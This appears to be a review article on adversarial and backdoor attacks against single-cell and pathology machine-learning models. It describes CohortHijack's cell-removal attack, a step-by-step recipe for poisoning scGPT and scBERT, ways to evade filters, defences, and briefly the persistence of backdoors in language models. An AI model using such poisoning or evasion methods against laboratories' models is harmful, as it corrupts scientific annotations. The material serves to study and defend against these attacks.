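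*Explainer-guided Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Binary Code Similarity Detection Models* (2025) reports the missing experiment for software security, testing samples made for each model on the others. Attacks guided by explanations transferred better than an existing attack to the two models that process code as a sequence, but the existing attack sometimes did better against models that process code as a graph.

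### Do different classifiers rely on the same genes?

If the same genes rank highly for two classifiers, an attacker could rank genes using one classifier and use that list to attack the other. Bontonou and colleagues compared such lists for several kinds of model, whose balanced accuracy on the combined cancer task was between 99.4% and 99.6%. Logistic regression and multilayer perceptrons tended to have similar top genes, but otherwise the lists could differ considerably. Some of the disagreement came from the ranking method, since two ways of ranking genes for the same logistic regression also gave different lists.

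Even models of the same type can differ in which genes they rank highest. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2025) fitted 10,000 logistic regressions with varying regularisation strength to tumour and normal samples from TCGA. The most strongly and most weakly regularised models differed in accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points, yet the gene *HMGCS2* was among the top 50 in 73 of 100 data splits for the strongly regularised models and in none for the weakly regularised ones. In *Tree Depth and Sample-Quality-Associated Features*, Chowdhury and Kamal (2026) used random forests to select genes that distinguish 33 cancer types. Forests with trees limited to five levels shared about 270 of their top 500 genes with forests of unlimited depth, whereas forests that differed only in random seed shared about 457 to 482.

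Other comparisons found more agreement. In *Leveraging Multi-Model Machine Learning Algorithms for Tumor–Normal Classification and Discovery of Biomarkers*, five tree-based classifiers of colorectal tumours repeatedly ranked genes such as *CDH3* and *ETV4* near the top. In *Interpretable Multi-Cancer Early Detection Using SHAP-Based Machine Learning on Tumor-Educated Platelet RNA*, agreement varied by gene. *SLC38A2* ranked highly in a neural network, XGBoost and a support vector machine, while *SLC39A8* was important in only a few models.

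These overlaps don't measure how often attacks transfer, because a gene outside a model's top 50 can still affect its output. An important gene may also be a poor target. Bontonou and colleagues replaced the values of top-ranked genes with those of a reference sample (the average healthy sample in the breast cancer task), which is close to what FIMBA does. Replacing roughly the top 1,400 genes did not disrupt their perceptron's predictions, because the remaining genes carried the same information. However, replacing a small share of genes disrupted the predictions of one of the logistic regressions.

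Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*, traced cell-type predictions back to individual genes in scGPT and Cell2Sentence, which reads a cell as a list of gene names in order of expression. In both models, known marker genes ranked well above chance. They then measured how much shared markers favoured one cell type over the other in four pairs of closely related blood cell types, each pair sharing two markers. Without their interactions with the cell's other genes, the shared markers contributed almost nothing. Changing such a marker might therefore alter one cell's label but not another's, and a gene ranking from ten cells might help an attacker less than it did in FIMBA.

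### Turning one tissue into another

In *Cellular State Transformations Using Generative Adversarial Networks*, Targonski, Shealy and colleagues (2019) trained a generator network to alter bulk tissue samples so that a classifier gave them a chosen label. The classifier was a multilayer perceptron, and the main data were 11,688 GTEx samples from 53 tissues. Training rewarded the generator for fooling the classifier, producing realistic samples, keeping the changes small and staying close to typical samples of the chosen tissue.

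In six tests using 36 to 4,386 genes, the classifier gave the chosen label to 99.8–100% of the altered samples. However, Targonski and colleagues wanted to learn which genes distinguish tissues, so they accepted large changes; a gene could go from silent to its maximum. On a two-dimensional map, the altered samples lay among real samples of the chosen tissue, suggesting that many of the "wrong" labels were reasonable.

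The generator raised many of the same genes across tissues. With heart muscle as the chosen label, the researchers listed the 20 genes raised most for samples from each of the 53 tissues. These lists could have contained 1,060 different genes but contained only 85, whereas the lists of genes lowered most contained 642. One fixed set of increases might therefore make the classifier label many tissues as heart muscle, which would mean that the perturbation transfers across tissues. The researchers did not test this, since the generator computed new changes for every sample.

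They also "decided it was not necessary to test across different MLPs" (multilayer perceptrons), because they took an early image study by Szegedy and colleagues to show that adversarial examples are essentially the same across networks trained with different data or settings. That finding makes transfer plausible, but Katzir and Elovici found that transfer can be rare even between networks that differ only in their starting weights.

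A recent image experiment is closer to what Targonski and colleagues did because it also used a trained generator. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) describes training the generator against one ResNet and testing its perturbations on four other ResNets with different training settings. The perturbations reproduced 82–91% of the errors they had caused in the first ResNet. Transfer to four vision transformers was much weaker. The assumption may therefore be roughly right for similar networks, but the experiment gives little evidence about a random forest, a classifier that uses other genes, or samples from another laboratory.

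The altered tissue samples might well have passed all those tests, but only because they had moved so far towards the chosen tissue. To find a weakness that two classifiers share, the researchers would have had to limit the changes enough to keep the original tissue recognisable.

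## Changing a cell's label by removing other cells

The attacks described so far edit the expression values of the cells or samples they target. CohortHijack, which Vashagh and Vashagh published in August 2026, instead removes other cells from the query dataset, leaving the target cell and the classifier unchanged. It works because many annotation pipelines adjust a cell's label to agree with the cells around it. The remaining data are all genuine measurements, so a filter for aberrant values would not detect the attack.

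### How neighbours can outvote a cell

In the pipeline that Vashagh and Vashagh attacked, a classifier first gives each cell a probability for every cell type. The pipeline then mixes these probabilities with the votes of the 25 most similar cells in the query dataset. In its simplest form, the final score for cell type $c$ is

$$s_c = (1-\lambda)\,p_c + \lambda\,v_c$$

where $p_c$ is the cell's own probability for that type, $v_c$ is the support for it among the neighbours, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the neighbours, between 0 and 1. The cell gets the label with the highest score.

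Suppose a classifier gives a bone-marrow cell a probability of 0.55 for "monocyte" and 0.45 for "neutrophil". For simplicity, let ten neighbours cast one vote each, with a $\lambda$ of 0.5. Six of them vote "monocyte". An attacker removes two of those six, and the next two most similar cells replace them. If both replacements vote "neutrophil", the label changes.

| Step | Monocyte votes | Monocyte score | Neutrophil score | Label |
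|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 6 of 10 | 0.575 | 0.425 | Monocyte |
| Two monocyte voters removed | 4 of 10 | 0.475 | 0.525 | Neutrophil |
| One neutrophil voter also removed | 5 of 10 | 0.525 | 0.475 | Monocyte |

The last row shows how removing more cells can undo the attack. The third cell removed is a neutrophil, and a monocyte replaces it. The outcome depends on both the cells removed and the cells that replace them. Vashagh and Vashagh also found in their experiments that removing more cells sometimes gave a weaker result.

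A cell's label is much harder to change when the classifier is confident. If the classifier gave the same cell a probability of 0.95 for "monocyte", all ten neighbours would have to vote "neutrophil" before the label changed. The attack can shift a score by at most $\lambda$, so it has little effect on a pipeline that puts little weight on the neighbours. When Vashagh and Vashagh switched off the neighbour votes, the effect disappeared.

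### Removing up to 5% of the cells

The researchers tested PBMC3k, the blood-cell dataset that Fievet and colleagues also attacked, and Paul15. The version of Paul15 distributed with the analysis package Scanpy contains 2,730 myeloid progenitors, immature cells developing into several kinds of blood cell. The classifiers were logistic regression and a linear support vector machine with its scores converted to probabilities. Across the four combinations of dataset and classifier, the researchers chose 1,200 target cells for which the classifier had lower confidence.

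They compared three simple ways of choosing which cells to remove. The table shows how many of the support vector machine's targets changed label after 5% of the query cells were removed.

| Cells removed | Paul15 | PBMC3k |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.63% | 0.37% |
| Nearest to the target | 11.33% | 4.67% |
| Same class as the target | 17.39% | 5.67% |

Removing random cells, the baseline, had very little effect. Removing cells of the target's class was about 11 times as effective on Paul15 and about 15 times as effective on PBMC3k, although the PBMC3k ratio is based on only a few changed labels. Vashagh and Vashagh describe targeted removal as consistently stronger than random removal only on Paul15.

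A budget of 5% is large for an attack on one cell. The query cells were 35% of each dataset, or about 955 cells for Paul15, so 5% is about 48 cells, nearly twice the number of neighbours that vote on a label. Removing the nearest 48 replaces every neighbour that originally voted, yet almost 89% of the Paul15 targets kept their labels. Most cells evidently have enough similar cells beyond their closest neighbours for the vote to give the same label.

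Using a search to choose the cells was more effective and needed far fewer removals. A greedy search removes whichever cell weakens the current label most, then repeats this on the remaining cells. It can get stuck because it passes over removals that don't help immediately but may let in a helpful voter later. Vashagh and Vashagh therefore also tried a multi-start search, which begins from several choices, and a beam search, which keeps several promising removal sets at once.

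The multi-start search changed the labels of 24.33% of the Paul15 targets for the support vector machine and 19.67% for logistic regression. If the 1,200 targets were divided equally, these are 73 and 59 out of 300, and the difference between the classifiers could plausibly be due to chance. In successful cases, the median removal was 0.64% of the query cells, or about six. On average, fewer than 0.4% of the other cells changed label, or fewer than four in a set of 955. Someone comparing the overall cell-type proportions before and after would probably not notice a difference.

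These rates describe cells selected for their uncertainty, so a rate of 24% does not mean that an attacker could relabel a quarter of a dataset. The rates also count changed labels whether or not the new label is wrong, and for a progenitor halfway between two types, the new label may be as defensible as the old one.

Within this selection, neither low confidence nor the rarity of the cell type reliably identified the vulnerable cells. Confidence may be unreliable because the formula can give two cells the same probability of 0.55, and so the same reported confidence score, when one has nine supporting neighbours and the other has six.

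Vashagh and Vashagh attribute the stronger results on Paul15 to overlapping cell populations. In developing blood, each cell type changes gradually into the next, so a cell near a transition has neighbours of both types. The labels may also have contributed. The groups in Scanpy's processed version of PBMC3k come from clustering the same cells by similarity. If the researchers used those groups as the correct labels, a cell's neighbours would rarely have different labels, because clustering tends to put similar cells in the same group.

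### The majority vote in CellTypist

The pipeline above was built for the experiment, so Vashagh and Vashagh also tested CellTypist, an established tool. Unlike the formula, CellTypist's majority vote within each small cluster does not use the classifier's confidence about each cell.

CellTypist's source code shows that a cell's independent label does not depend on the other cells in the query dataset. The tool scales each gene using an average and a standard deviation stored with the trained model. For the vote, it selects up to 2,500 highly variable genes from the query cells, compresses them into 50 principal components, links each cell to its ten nearest neighbours and divides the resulting network into many small clusters with the Leiden algorithm. Removing a cell can affect every one of these voting steps.

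The independent labels stayed the same in all 840 evaluations, as expected from the code, but the voted labels often changed. Vashagh and Vashagh had sorted the targets into context-sensitive cells and initially stable cells, and the table shows the share of each group whose voted label changed.

| Cells removed | Sensitive targets, 1% removed | Sensitive targets, 2% removed | Stable targets, 1% removed | Stable targets, 2% removed |
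|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 26.67% | 27.33% | 4.00% | 5.33% |
| Nearest to the target | 46.67% | 40.00% | 3.33% | 10.00% |
| Same voted label as the target | 46.67% | 50.00% | 6.67% | 3.33% |

The samples appear to be small, since the percentages and the total of 840 fit 30 cells per group, with five random removals and one of each targeted kind for every cell at each budget. If so, 50% is 15 of 30 cells, with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. The fall from 46.67% to 40% when the researchers removed more of the nearest cells would be a difference of two cells. The difference between the two groups is far too large to be due to chance, but the first group consists of cells chosen for their sensitivity.

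Random removal was much more damaging here than in the first pipeline. It changed the labels of 27.33% of the context-sensitive targets at the 2% budget, more than half the rate of the best targeted method. The voted label also changed for about 10% of the other cells, compared with less than 0.4% in the controlled search. Vashagh and Vashagh therefore call the result instability in the query dataset rather than a fully localised attack. An attacker could often change the label of a sensitive cell, but would also change many other labels, with little control over which ones.

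The voting rule causes some of the collateral change. Suppose a cluster has 16 cells that CellTypist first labels "B cell" and 14 that it labels "plasma cell", so the majority vote labels all 30 as B cells. If an attacker removes three of the 16, plasma cells have a majority of 14 to 13, and all 27 remaining cells change label. But 27 cells are only about 1% of a dataset the size of PBMC3k. Reaching 10% would take about ten such clusters, so the removals must also have altered clusters elsewhere in the data.

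Leiden is known to behave this way. It processes cells in a random order, and Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *scICER* that a different order can make clusters appear or disappear. *Benchmarking computational methods for single-cell chromatin data analysis*, which studied measurements of DNA accessibility, ran the clustering with five random seeds and found that forcing simple datasets into more clusters tended to increase the variation between runs, because the extra divisions split real groups at random. CellTypist deliberately divides the data finely. Reclustering the complete dataset with different seeds would show how much of the 10% comes from this randomness alone.

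CellTypist's code has another feature that an attacker might exploit, though Vashagh and Vashagh's datasets were too small to trigger it. The default clustering resolution is 5 for datasets below 5,000 cells and 10 for those from 5,000 up to 20,000. In a dataset of 5,020 cells, removing any 21 would halve the resolution and produce larger clusters throughout. Many uncertain cells could then get a different label.

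The effect on a laboratory also depends on how it runs CellTypist. Voting is optional, and the user guide, *A tool for semi-automatic cell type classification, harmonization and integration*, states that each cell's prediction is independent by default. A laboratory can also supply its own clusters. If the input file already contains a network of neighbours, the software reuses it instead of building a new one, which would probably reduce the changes far from the removed cells.

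Results for whole datasets are steadier than these figures might suggest. *Multiplets in scRNA-seq data* reports that removing droplets that had captured more than one cell merged five clusters of monocytes into three but left the cell-type annotations largely stable. In *The impact of package selection and versioning on single-cell RNA-seq analysis*, Rich, Moses and colleagues (2024) discarded cells at random from a dataset of about 10,000 blood cells. For most steps of the analysis, they had to discard more than three quarters of the cells before the results changed as much as they do between Scanpy and Seurat, the two main analysis packages. That is a lenient standard, since the two packages' clusterings scored only 0.53 on an index where 1 means identical. Neither study tracked individual uncertain cells, which CohortHijack targets.

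### What carries over to another classifier, dataset or tool

An attacker can apply the simple removal rules without access to the model. Finding the cells nearest to a target requires only the expression table. Removing cells of the same class also requires labels, but any annotation tool could provide approximate ones. These rules worked on both classifiers that Vashagh and Vashagh tested, so an attacker would not need to know which of the two a laboratory uses.

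Nearest-cell removal is close to a transfer test because, if both classifiers use the same principal components, it removes the same cells for a given target and leaves both with the same reduced dataset. Calculating a transfer rate, however, requires knowing whether the same targets changed label under both classifiers, which overall success rates don't show. The targets may also have differed, since the cells with uncertain labels could differ between the classifiers.

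The searches are repeated attacks, which look for a new removal set for each classifier and use its scores to choose the cells. Vashagh and Vashagh do not appear to have tried a set found for the support vector machine on logistic regression, or the reverse. Such sets might well transfer, because the same neighbours vote in both cases and two accurate classifiers would give most of them the same label. The second classifier's probability for the target cell could still prevent transfer. In the bone-marrow example, a second classifier that gave the cell a probability of 0.7 for "monocyte" would keep that label after the two removals, with a score of 0.55.

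The missing test could be run with little more than the existing code. A researcher could take the sets of cells whose removal changed the support vector machine's label, keep only the target cells to which logistic regression originally gave the same final label as the support vector machine, and run logistic regression on each reduced dataset. Removing the same number of randomly chosen cells would provide the baseline.

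A removal set cannot transfer to a new dataset because it lists specific cells that the new dataset does not contain. Only the rule for choosing cells can transfer, and its success rate fell from 17.39% on Paul15 to 5.67% on PBMC3k. An attacker could express a removal as a quality filter, such as a stricter limit on mitochondrial expression, and apply the same limit to other datasets. The new data would then determine which cells were removed and which cells' labels changed.

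A removal set could also fail in a different analysis package, even on the same cells. Rich and colleagues compared each cell's neighbours in Seurat and Scanpy under default settings. For a typical cell, the neighbours found by both packages made up only 11% of all those found by either, and matching the settings increased this overlap only slightly. Removing six cells chosen for their votes in a Scanpy pipeline might therefore have little or no effect on the label in a Seurat one. This problem did not arise in CohortHijack because its two classifiers shared the same processing.

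Tools that label each cell separately are immune to this kind of attack, unless they scale each gene by its average across the query dataset, which changes when cells are removed. SingleR is immune, and Bioconductor's *Using the classic mode* notes that its labels are the same whether a laboratory removes poor-quality cells before or after annotation. scType and pipelines in which an analyst labels clusters by hand are probably vulnerable, because they give one label to a whole cluster.

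## Hidden triggers in pretrained single-cell models

CohortHijack and the attacks described before it exploit weaknesses that a classifier or pipeline already has. An attacker who plants a backdoor creates the weakness during training, so the attack doesn't depend on other classifiers sharing it. The backdoor is in every copy of the poisoned model, and possibly in every model trained on the poisoned cells. *Unveiling potential threats* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2024) planted backdoors in three single-cell foundation models. In its main experiments, the trigger worked on more than 97% of cells, while accuracy on ordinary cells barely changed.

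### Why accuracy checks miss a backdoor

A model trained on poisoned data learns from two groups of cells at once. In its simplest form, training minimises

$$\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{clean}} J(\theta, x_i, y_i) \;+\; \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{poisoned}} J(\theta, T(x_j), y_t)$$

where $J$ is the loss, $T(x_j)$ is a cell with the trigger added and $y_t$ is the label the attacker wants. The first sum rewards correct annotation and the second rewards the attacker's rule. If ordinary cells never carry the trigger, the model can satisfy both.

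Suppose a linear classifier gives a B cell a margin of 3 over "T cell". Poisoned training adds a feature with a weight of −10 that is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. An ordinary B cell keeps its margin of 3, but a B cell with the trigger has a margin of −7. The poisoned classifier is exactly as accurate as before on test cells without the trigger. Even if five of 1,000 test cells carried the trigger, accuracy would fall by at most half a percentage point.

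Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the same difficulty with language models: poisoned models behave normally under almost all conditions. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) calls for tests designed to reveal behaviour that depends on a trigger, but a laboratory doesn't know what trigger to look for. With 2,000 genes, there are about 1.3 billion possible sets of three, before counting the values each gene could take.

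The attacker, by contrast, has to tamper with both the training and the query cells, but doesn't need gradients, access to the finished model or a new search for each cell.

### Poisoning 5% of the cells

Feng and colleagues began with the official pretrained version of scGPT and its example dataset of human pancreas cells. They randomly chose "pancreatic polypeptide", a type of hormone-producing cell, as the target label. They then poisoned the data used for fine-tuning:

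1. They ranked the cells of all other types by how heterogeneous their gene expression was, and took enough cells from the top to make up 5% of the training set.
2. In each of these cells, they reset every expression value below 2 to zero.
3. They changed the remaining values at random while keeping the cell's sequencing depth constant.
4. They relabelled the cell as pancreatic polypeptide.

After fine-tuning scGPT on this mixture, the researchers altered test cells in the same way, and the model gave 97.6% of them the target label. The same procedure worked on scBERT, which was pretrained specifically for cell annotation. For Geneformer, they designed a different trigger and used the model's own example dataset.

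| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Backdoored accuracy | Ordinary macro-F1 | Backdoored macro-F1 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| scGPT | 0.968 | 0.962 | 0.710 | 0.741 | 97.6% |
| scBERT | 0.966 | 0.968 | 0.612 | 0.643 | 100% |
| Geneformer | 0.862 | 0.857 | 0.840 | 0.836 | 100% |

All accuracy and macro-F1 scores are for unaltered test cells. Geneformer's accuracy fell by 0.5 percentage points, which could easily be ordinary variation between training runs, and scBERT's rose slightly. Macro-F1, which gives every cell type equal weight, rose by about 0.03 in both scGPT and scBERT, so a laboratory using this score to choose between the clean and poisoned versions would have picked the poisoned ones. In practice, a laboratory that downloaded a poisoned model would probably have no clean version for comparison.

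An attack success rate also needs a baseline, because an unpoisoned model might give some of the altered cells the target label anyway. The article's main text does not report one. This matters little for Geneformer, because its 100% is an average over different target labels, and an unpoisoned model, which gives each altered cell one label, could not match them all. The main scGPT result is for a single target label, but Feng and colleagues also tried others and found that success varied with the label. They suggest that the number of cells of the target type and their expression patterns may explain the variation.

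### How visible is the trigger?

The trigger in scGPT and scBERT is the absence of weak signals across the whole cell. If Feng and colleagues applied the threshold after the usual normalisation, its effect depends on how deeply the cell was sequenced. In the B cell with 2,000 counts described earlier, one molecule of a gene becomes 1.79 and two become 2.40, so the trigger erases every gene with a single molecule. In a cell with 10,000 counts, it erases every gene with six molecules or fewer.

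Higher thresholds made the attack more successful, probably because they set more values to zero and made the poisoned cells more distinctive. Poisoning a larger share of the cells also helped, up to a point. Both results suggest that an attacker has to accept a greater risk of discovery to make the attack more reliable.

Feng and colleagues consider the poisoned cells well concealed because they were scattered among ordinary cells on a UMAP plot. This is weak evidence, as it was when Sadria and colleagues judged perturbations by eye. A poisoned cell has a normal sequencing depth but fewer detected genes than other cells of that depth, so plotting the number of detected genes against depth might expose it.

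The poisoned labels might also make one cell type look too common. In a training set of 10,000 cells, 5% is 500 poisoned cells. If only 200 cells were really pancreatic polypeptide cells, 71% of the cells with that label would be poisoned. An analyst who knew roughly how common these cells are might notice, although an attacker could avoid this by choosing a common type as the target.

### Why Geneformer needed a different trigger

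Unlike scGPT and scBERT, Geneformer takes a ranked list of genes as input. It divides each gene's expression by a typical value for that gene, sorts the genes by the result and leaves out unexpressed genes. A simplified four-gene cell shows how this affects the scGPT trigger.

| Gene | Original value | Typical value | Original relative value | Value with trigger | Relative value with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
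| A | 8 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 1.13 |
| B | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 4 | 2.67 |
| C | 1.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | – |
| D | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 0 | – |

The trigger changes Geneformer's input from D, B, A, C to B, A. It removes the two genes with the lowest values in the expression table, D and C, which ranked first and last in the input. Gene D ranked first because its value, though low, is unusually high for that gene. The changes to genes A and B have no effect, since B still ranks above A.

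A trigger for Geneformer therefore has to change which genes are in the ranking or the order they appear in. An attacker could, for example, raise the expression values of a fixed set of genes enough to put them at the top. Feng and colleagues explain their own design in the article's supplement.

The scGPT trigger might still have worked on Geneformer, because a model could learn to recognise a ranking with many genes missing, but Feng and colleagues do not report trying it. Their results show that both kinds of model are easy to backdoor. They do not show that the attack transfers, because it was repeated on Geneformer with a new trigger.

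Evidence from DNA models suggests that the form of the input can determine whether a backdoor works. *Poisoning the Genome* (Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) found that one trigger worked in a model that reads DNA letter by letter but never in a model that reads it in blocks of six letters.

scGPT and scBERT offer a closer comparison, since Feng and colleagues used the same recipe, dataset and default settings for both. An attacker who released one poisoned dataset could probably backdoor either model without knowing which one a laboratory would train. But Feng and colleagues' public code has separate poisoning scripts for each model, and the recipe includes random changes, so the two models may not have been trained on exactly the same poisoned cells.

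### The same backdoor on new cells

A backdoor is useful to an attacker only if its trigger works on cells unlike those in the poisoned training set. Feng and colleagues tested this with the Myeloid dataset, where the models had to predict which cancer type a cell came from. The training set covered six cancer types, none of which appeared in the test set. Feng and colleagues report success rates of 0.986 for scGPT and 0.987 for scBERT with one of the six as the target label.

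The experiment kept the poisoned model and the trigger recipe fixed while changing the cancer types, so it tests whether a perturbation transfers to new data. The models had evidently learned to recognise the trigger itself, not just altered versions of the six cancers in their training data.

The result is weaker evidence of damage, because the correct answer was not among the models' possible labels and they would have mislabelled every test cell even without an attack. For the same reason, Feng and colleagues could not measure clean accuracy. The experiment does show that the attacker could choose which wrong label the cells received. If an unpoisoned model spread the unfamiliar cells evenly over the six labels, about 17% would get the target label by chance. That share could be higher if one cancer dominated the training set, but chance is very unlikely to explain a rate of almost 99%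 in both models.

Batch effects are a more realistic obstacle. Feng and colleagues' project page shows noticeable batch effects in the Brain, Immune and Spleen datasets. For scGPT, the researchers also tested the trigger on cells from a different batch than the poisoned training cells. In another test, they used different gene-selection methods for the poisoned data during training and annotation. The article's main text gives no success rates for these tests, only the general conclusion that scGPT was consistently vulnerable. The public code lists scripts for both tests only under scGPT.

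A trigger that affects the whole cell should be robust to changes in gene selection. If a pipeline drops half the genes, the weak signals are still missing from the other half. A trigger made of three specific genes could stop working if the pipeline dropped just one of them.

Sequencing depth could be more of a problem. With the normalisation assumed above, a single molecule has a value above 2 in any cell with 1,500 counts or fewer. Even unaltered, such a cell has no values between 0 and 2, so it partly resembles a triggered cell. A backdoor learned from deeply sequenced cells might activate by accident in a shallow dataset and cause the model to label many cells as the target type. scGPT's binning of expression values could weaken the resemblance. High accuracy on the pancreas test cells cannot rule out accidental activation in another laboratory's data. Running the backdoored model on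 unaltered cells of different depths would be an easy check.

### Models that inherit a backdoor and models that never had one

In all their main experiments, Feng and colleagues started from clean pretrained models and added the poison during fine-tuning. They warn that attackers could also release poisoned models for others to fine-tune, but they do not report testing whether a backdoor survives when a second laboratory fine-tunes the model on clean cells. This fine-tuning changes the model's parameters and could erase the backdoor.

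Outside single-cell biology, *Training on Clean Data but Getting Backdoored Models!* describes an attack on models that process computer code. The attacker poisons an encoder, the part of the model that produces embeddings, and releases it. Users who fine-tune it on entirely clean data still end up with a backdoored model, and inspecting their data cannot reveal the attack.

With single-cell models, the attacker may also have no "pancreatic polypeptide" label to target in the released model, because the laboratory chooses its cell-type labels during fine-tuning. The attacker could instead train the encoder to give any cell with the trigger an embedding close to those of real pancreatic polypeptide cells. The laboratory's own classifier would then assign the label. This would probably work best where the laboratory trains only a small classifier on the embeddings and leaves the encoder unchanged,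 which would preserve the backdoor just as it can preserve protection gained through adversarial training.

This does not mean that the trigger would work on a model that was never poisoned. If a laboratory fine-tunes the official scGPT on clean data, its model has no rule connecting missing weak signals with pancreatic polypeptide cells. The model might still mislabel some cells with the trigger, because the trigger is a large perturbation that removes information, but there is no obvious reason why these errors would tend towards the attacker's label.

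The same holds for different versions of one model. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) uses a 6-layer and an 18-layer version of Geneformer, and poisoning one would not put a backdoor in the other.

Neither Feng and colleagues' article nor the experiments listed with their code include a test of the trigger on unpoisoned models. Such a test would take little work, because the researchers already had clean and backdoored versions of scGPT and scBERT and a set of altered pancreas cells. They could run the altered cells through both clean models and count separately how many get the target label and how many get any wrong label. The first count would also provide the missing baseline for the attack success rate. If that count were high, the trigger would be an evasion attack as well as a backdoor, and it would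 threaten laboratories that had never downloaded anything from the attacker.

A related test would be to run one set of altered cells through both backdoored models. Since scGPT and scBERT learned the same kind of trigger, the same cells would probably activate both backdoors, provided they had the same target label. Success would show only that both models had been poisoned in a compatible way, not that they naturally share a weakness.

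### Checking files, retraining and filtering

Feng and colleagues suggest several defences. The simplest is to check a download's hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If it matches the hash provided by a trusted publisher, probably nobody altered the file on the way. The check doesn't help if the publisher's own file was already poisoned. Feng and colleagues recommend SHA1, but researchers have produced two different files with the same SHA1 hash, so a newer method such as SHA-256 would be safer.

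They also suggest retraining a suspicious model on clean cells, citing earlier work in which this was effective. However, Microsoft notes that a range of safety training methods failed to remove backdoors in experiments by the AI company Anthropic. Those experiments used language models, so the result may not apply to cell annotation. But a laboratory that retrains a model without knowing the trigger cannot directly check whether the backdoor is gone.

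Other defences are designed to find the poison. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) divides them into those that filter the data and those that inspect or repair the model. STRIP, a data filter, flags inputs that produce suspiciously certain predictions. Fine-pruning, a repair method, removes parts of the network that are inactive on clean data, since these may respond only to the trigger.

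*OmicsDefense*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, filters data with weighted divergence filtering. A divergence measures how much two distributions differ, so the filter presumably looks for cells whose expression or embeddings differ from what is normal. The paper tests the filter on seven foundation models: Geneformer, scGPT, scCELLO, scPRINT, LangCell, UCE and scFoundation. On pancreas and myeloid datasets, it reports that the filter reduced attack success by 98.7% on average and preserved clean accuracy.

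If this is a relative reduction, an attack that originally succeeded on 97.6% of cells would succeed on about 1.3%. The average also limits how poorly the defence could have performed on any one of the 14 combinations of seven models and two datasets. If each combination counts equally and no reduction exceeds 100%, the smallest possible reduction is about 82%, which would require a 100% reduction in the other 13. This is strong evidence that the defence works on models that take in gene expression in quite different ways.

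It is less clear whether a defence set up for one model or dataset protects another. The abstract does not state whether the developers tuned the filter separately for each model or dataset, what data a defender needs, or whether they tested the filter against attacks designed to evade it.

Tuning could make a large difference because the filter needs a cutoff for what counts as suspicious. A researcher who knows which cells are poisoned can choose a cutoff that separates them from the rest, but a laboratory has to choose without that knowledge. If 500 of 10,000 cells are poisoned, a filter that catches 99% of them and wrongly rejects 2% of the others removes 495 poisoned cells and 190 good ones. If most of those 190 belong to a rare cell type, overall accuracy may hardly change even though the model can no longer recognise that type.

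The filter also needs a reference for what normal cells look like. If the reference is a trusted set of clean cells, the defence would be hard to use on a tissue that nobody has studied. Using the rest of the dataset instead avoids the need for a trusted set, but a batch of clean cells from another protocol might then look as unusual as the poisoned ones.

The defence would transfer better between models if it measured the difference using only the expression table, because a laboratory could then clean a dataset once and train any model on it. A filter that uses a model's embeddings would have to run again for every model. Applying either filter to a laboratory's own training cells would not remove a backdoor already present in a downloaded model.

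An attacker who knew about the filter could choose a weaker trigger, such as one that resets only values below 1 instead of 2. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that this would make the attack less reliable, so the filter could still be useful even if it missed some poisoned cells. A researcher could measure the remaining protection by setting the filter's cutoff on pancreas cells poisoned for scGPT, then applying it unchanged to myeloid cells poisoned for Geneformer with progressively weaker triggers.

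## Direct transfer tests on pathology images and DNA models

Researchers have tested whether adversarial perturbations transfer between tissue-image models, an experiment that is missing for cell annotation. A perturbation made on one model caused errors in all the others they tried. Studies of DNA models have mostly repeated the same attacks on each model separately.

### One noise pattern for every image

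Like its single-cell counterpart, a pathology foundation model produces embeddings on which a laboratory can train a small classifier, but its inputs are microscope images of stained tissue. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, searched for a single noise pattern that would disrupt the embedding of almost any image. In essence, they solved

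$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(f(x_i),\,f(x_i+\delta)\big), \qquad |\delta|\le\epsilon$$

where $x_i$ is one of $N$ images, $f$ is the foundation model, $\delta$ is the noise pattern and $\epsilon$ limits the change to each pixel value. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. If an embedding had only two numbers, changing it from (3, 4) to (4, 3) would give a cosine of 0.96, while changing it to (4, −3) would give 0.

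The formula contains no labels and no classifier, so the attacker doesn't need to know what a laboratory uses the embeddings for.

Wang and colleagues used 900 images of human colorectal tissue, 100 from each of nine classes such as fat, mucus and tumour. They adjusted the pattern with a form of PGD after every five images and went through the set ten times, for 1,800 small steps in total. The pattern could change pixel values by at most 20 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, or about 8% of the range. The search took 13 minutes on one graphics card. Using 100,000 images gave no significant improvement.

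Two additions, attention dropping and random masking, made the pattern transfer better. The seven models in the study are all vision transformers, which cut an image into small square patches and combine information across them using a mechanism called attention. Attention dropping leaves attention out of the gradient calculation, so the pattern has to disrupt the patches themselves. Random masking presumably hides a different part of the input at each step, which would keep the pattern from relying on any one region. Without these additions, the pattern did more damage to the source model and less to the others. Wang and colleagues explain that it had overfitted to the source model's attention patterns, which other models only partly share.

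### Accuracy on models the attacker never used

For each foundation model, the researchers trained a linear classifier on embeddings of unaltered images. They then added the noise pattern to test images from 50 patients who were not in the training data. The table shows accuracy for a pattern made on the model UNI2-h.

| Model | Role | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | Source | 97.37% | 12.27% |
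| Virchow2 | Target | 97.23% | 25.52% |
| Prov-GigaPath | Target | 96.42% | 48.69% |

Random guessing among nine equally common classes would give 11%, so the source model's predictions carried almost no useful information. The other four models also lost accuracy. Wang and colleagues then used each of the seven models in turn as the source, and the patterns transferred between all pairs.

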